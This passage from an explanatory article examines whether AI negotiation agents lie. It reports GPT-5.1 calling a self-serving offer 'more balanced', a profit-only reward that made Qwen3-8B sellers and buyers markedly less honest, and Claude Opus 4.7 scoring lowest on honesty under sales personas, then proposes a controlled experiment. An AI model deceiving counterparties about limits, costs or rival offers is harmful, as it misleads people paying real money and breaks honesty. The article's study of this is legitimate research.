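Some agents in the direct negotiations over goods made false claims that their partners could challenge. GPT-5.1 called its offer "more balanced", though the offer raised its own share of the gain from 27 to 93 percent. The other agent objected and got better terms. Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a larger simulated market in which agents act for customers and businesses, also tested how agents respond to misleading claims. The researchers wrote those claims, so the tests measure how easily agents are fooled, not whether they choose to lie.

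### Training an agent for profit

A developer can turn the incentive in the rules into a lasting disposition by training a model on its negotiation results. *Used Car Salesbots?* did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, rewarding it with its share of the available gain, or zero if there was no deal. The reward had no term for honesty or deception.

Training only the buyer moved prices in its favor by about 45 percent of the available gain and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training only the seller moved prices the other way by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by as much as 0.72. These are large drops from the untrained model's score of about 2. With one seller-training method, the average price was above the buyer's limit, and the untrained buyers lost money.

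Training both sides together didn't cancel out the advantage. Prices shifted towards the seller and more negotiations failed. When one side was informed, the total gain fell by up to 14 percent of what was available.

The trained buyers and sellers used different tactics. Buyers trained with one method lost almost all of their advantage without messages, so their gains came largely from what they said. Sellers trained with the same method still got high prices without messages. But when they didn't know the buyer's limit, removing messages cut their rate of agreement from 63 to 2.5 percent, so their demands needed some friendly talk to be acceptable.

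The experiment used one small model with step-by-step reasoning turned off, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models. It still shows that a developer who wants only a better negotiator can accidentally produce a less honest one.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it interacts with, including by creating false impressions with technically true statements. Its standards for professional conduct include not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person Claude works for. Claude may still decline to share information.

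A buyer's agent that followed these rules could open with a low offer and refuse to discuss its limit. It could not invent a rival offer, or say "I can't go above $80" if its limit was $100. These rules are stricter than the American Bar Association's standard for lawyers, which ordinarily allows bluffing about a limit.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, has a narrower main rule on honesty. By default, the assistant should not mislead the user by making false statements or withholding facts that would change the user's understanding. The rule normally protects a customer talking to a shop's assistant, because the customer is the user. But when a customer's assistant writes to a shop, the shop is usually not the user, so the rule doesn't settle whether the assistant may bluff. Other parts of the Model Spec still forbid helping with illegal acts, which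 would include fraud.

The bargaining experiments suggest that published rules don't reliably predict what agents do. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest average honesty score of the five models, according to both automated judges. The experiment gave each agent a persona, such as a market vendor, much as a company that deploys a sales agent will give it a role, a product and a price limit. One could argue that the constitution applies to sincere statements and not to role-play that a user has set up, but a model that treats a company's prompt as role-play may mislead a buyer who is paying real money.

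### Would users keep an honest agent?

Even if a developer succeeded in training a completely honest agent, its users might switch to a competitor's agent that got them better prices.

Take a sale in which the two sides' limits are equally likely to lie anywhere between $0 and $100, and the agents split the difference between the prices they name. A candid agent names its user's true limit. A shading agent names the equilibrium price worked out by Chatterjee and Samuelson, but never one that could lose its user money. Averaged over all possible pairs, including those that don't trade, the gains are:

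| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Seller's average gain | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | Candid | $8.33 | $8.33 |
| Shading | Candid | $10.68 | $5.21 |
| Candid | Shading | $5.21 | $10.68 |
| Shading | Shading | $7.03 | $7.03 |

A user does better with a shading agent than with a candid one, by 28 percent if the other side's agent is candid and by 35 percent if it shades. If everyone uses shading agents, everyone ends up 16 percent worse off than if all the agents were candid. Under these rules, candid agents would lose customers unless something else kept them in use.

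Users might not notice that their agent is getting them worse deals. In two of Project Deal's four parallel markets, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less, when the average price was about $20. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of these markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results from Haiku. The models differed in ability, not honesty, but a household that made a few purchases would find it just as hard to tell how much an agent's honesty had cost it. A company that ran thousands of negotiations could measure the difference and switch agents.

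An honest agent also doesn't have to be candid. If it offers $68 when its user would pay $90, it hasn't said anything false. It can shade its prices like any other agent without making false statements about costs, limits or rivals. The experiment with GPT-5.2's messages suggests that an agent may lose little by giving up those statements. But *Used Car Salesbots?* can't show whether a less honest model would beat a more honest one, because each model negotiated only against itself, so its average share had to be about half whether or not it lied.

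An honest agent gives up more when the rules ask for a report instead of an offer. If a marketplace asks each agent to list its deliveries, an agent can't leave one out without making a false declaration. An honest agent would therefore give up any profit from hiding a delivery, while a dishonest competitor could take it.

Rules that make honesty the best strategy remove this pressure, so honest agents are most likely to stay in use under them. A user gains nothing by switching to a dishonest agent in a second-price auction, or in a marketplace that does the work itself and splits the bill as described earlier. Training can still help under such rules by preventing pointless lies like those under top trading cycles.

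An agent with a reputation for honesty might also be worth more to some users. A buyer who can't pay more than $80 has no way to prove it, and would benefit from an agent whose word sellers trusted. But a buyer with a limit of $100 could tell the same agent that the limit was $80. The agent would repeat the figure sincerely, and sellers would soon learn to trust the agent's figures less. Even with proof of which model runs the agent, sellers wouldn't know whether its user had told it the truth.

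### Which predictions have been tested

| Prediction | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents misreport more when it pays | Matching procedures | Mostly confirmed, with more errors under complicated procedures |
| Buyers understate their limits and sellers overstate theirs | *Used Car Salesbots?* | Many misleading claims, but informed agents conceded too much |
| Agents lose mainly sales with small gains | Auctions with three buyers and three sellers | Not a direct test; with exact figures public, nine of ten models completed fewer trades where margins were wide |
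| Shading shrinks as more traders compete | None | The number of traders never changed |
| Agents understate an issue that they expect to win | Division of two issues | Nobody recorded what the agents claimed about their values |
| Fines reduce phantom tasks but not hidden tasks or decoys | None | Untested |
| The kind of deal and the way costs combine decide which lies about tasks pay | None | Untested |

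*Used Car Salesbots?* couldn't test whether agents fail to close sales that offer only small gains, because the buyer's limit was always above the seller's. Between 97.5 and 100 percent of negotiations ended in a deal.

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* included a two-issue test in which each agent preferred a different issue, much like the earlier 60/40 example. Splitting both issues equally achieved 75 percent of the maximum total value, and successful negotiations averaged between 75 and 84 percent. The agents often failed to trade the issue they cared about less for the one they cared about more. They had instructions to keep their values private, so the result could reflect caution, poor reasoning or deliberate misreporting.

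None of these studies compares task-, state- and worth-oriented domains or varies how costs combine. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* cites Rosenschein and Zlotkin's three types and includes a task-allocation test, in which three agents had six rounds to agree on exactly the same division of five tasks. They succeeded in only 1 of 24 trials. Even successful trials wouldn't have tested the theory, because the agents had different private costs for the same tasks. In a task-oriented domain, each agent has its own list of tasks, but all agents share the same cost function.

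### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment could use the postmen example. Two agents would each receive a private list of letters and declare a list to a program, which would calculate the deal. The experimenters could then compare each declared list with the real one, so no judge would have to rate the agents' honesty. They could also calculate exactly how much an agent gained or lost by each lie.

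The most useful comparison would keep the map and the letters the same and change only the deal, from a fixed division to an all-or-nothing lottery. On the ring road, an agent that hides the nearby letter gains 2 units under the fixed division but loses 0.25 under the lottery. On the map with two roads, an agent that invents a distant letter gains 1 unit under the fixed division but loses 1.5 under the lottery. If agents lie because of the rules, they should hide and invent letters under the fixed division and stop under the lottery.

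To test the effect of costs, the experimenters could keep the lottery and change the map. Where three roads meet at a junction, an agent gains 0.22 units by inventing a letter on the short road. If the experimenters closed enough roads to leave no loops, costs would be concave and agents should no longer gain by inventing letters. The agent whose list costs more should still sometimes gain by hiding letters, but the other agent should not.

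Further trials could change the type of domain. If the destination had limited storage space, one agent's deliveries could block or help the other's, so an agent could hide a goal that its partner would achieve anyway. If late or partial deliveries had some value, the domain would be worth-oriented, and agents could lie about how much each delivery mattered.

Separating the effect of the rules from the effect of training would require running the same negotiations with several models and several instructions. One instruction could be to get the best result for the user, another could add that every declaration must be true, and a third could allow bluffing. If lying changed with the deal while the model and instruction stayed fixed, the rules would be the cause. If it changed only with the model, training would be the more likely explanation.

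An agent might also tell the truth because it failed to find the profitable lie. To test this, an experiment could give half of the agents a calculator that shows the expected gain from any declaration. If agents are honest without the calculator but lie with it, the difficulty of the arithmetic kept them honest, not their training. The maps should be new, since the published examples may be in the models' training data.

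With about 100 independent negotiations in each condition, the experiment would usually detect a rise in lying from 10 to 25 percent. The smallest incentives would be harder to study, because an agent may reasonably ignore a gain of 0.22 units on a 6-unit walk. The experimenters could start with the ring road, where changing the deal turns a gain of 2 units into a loss.
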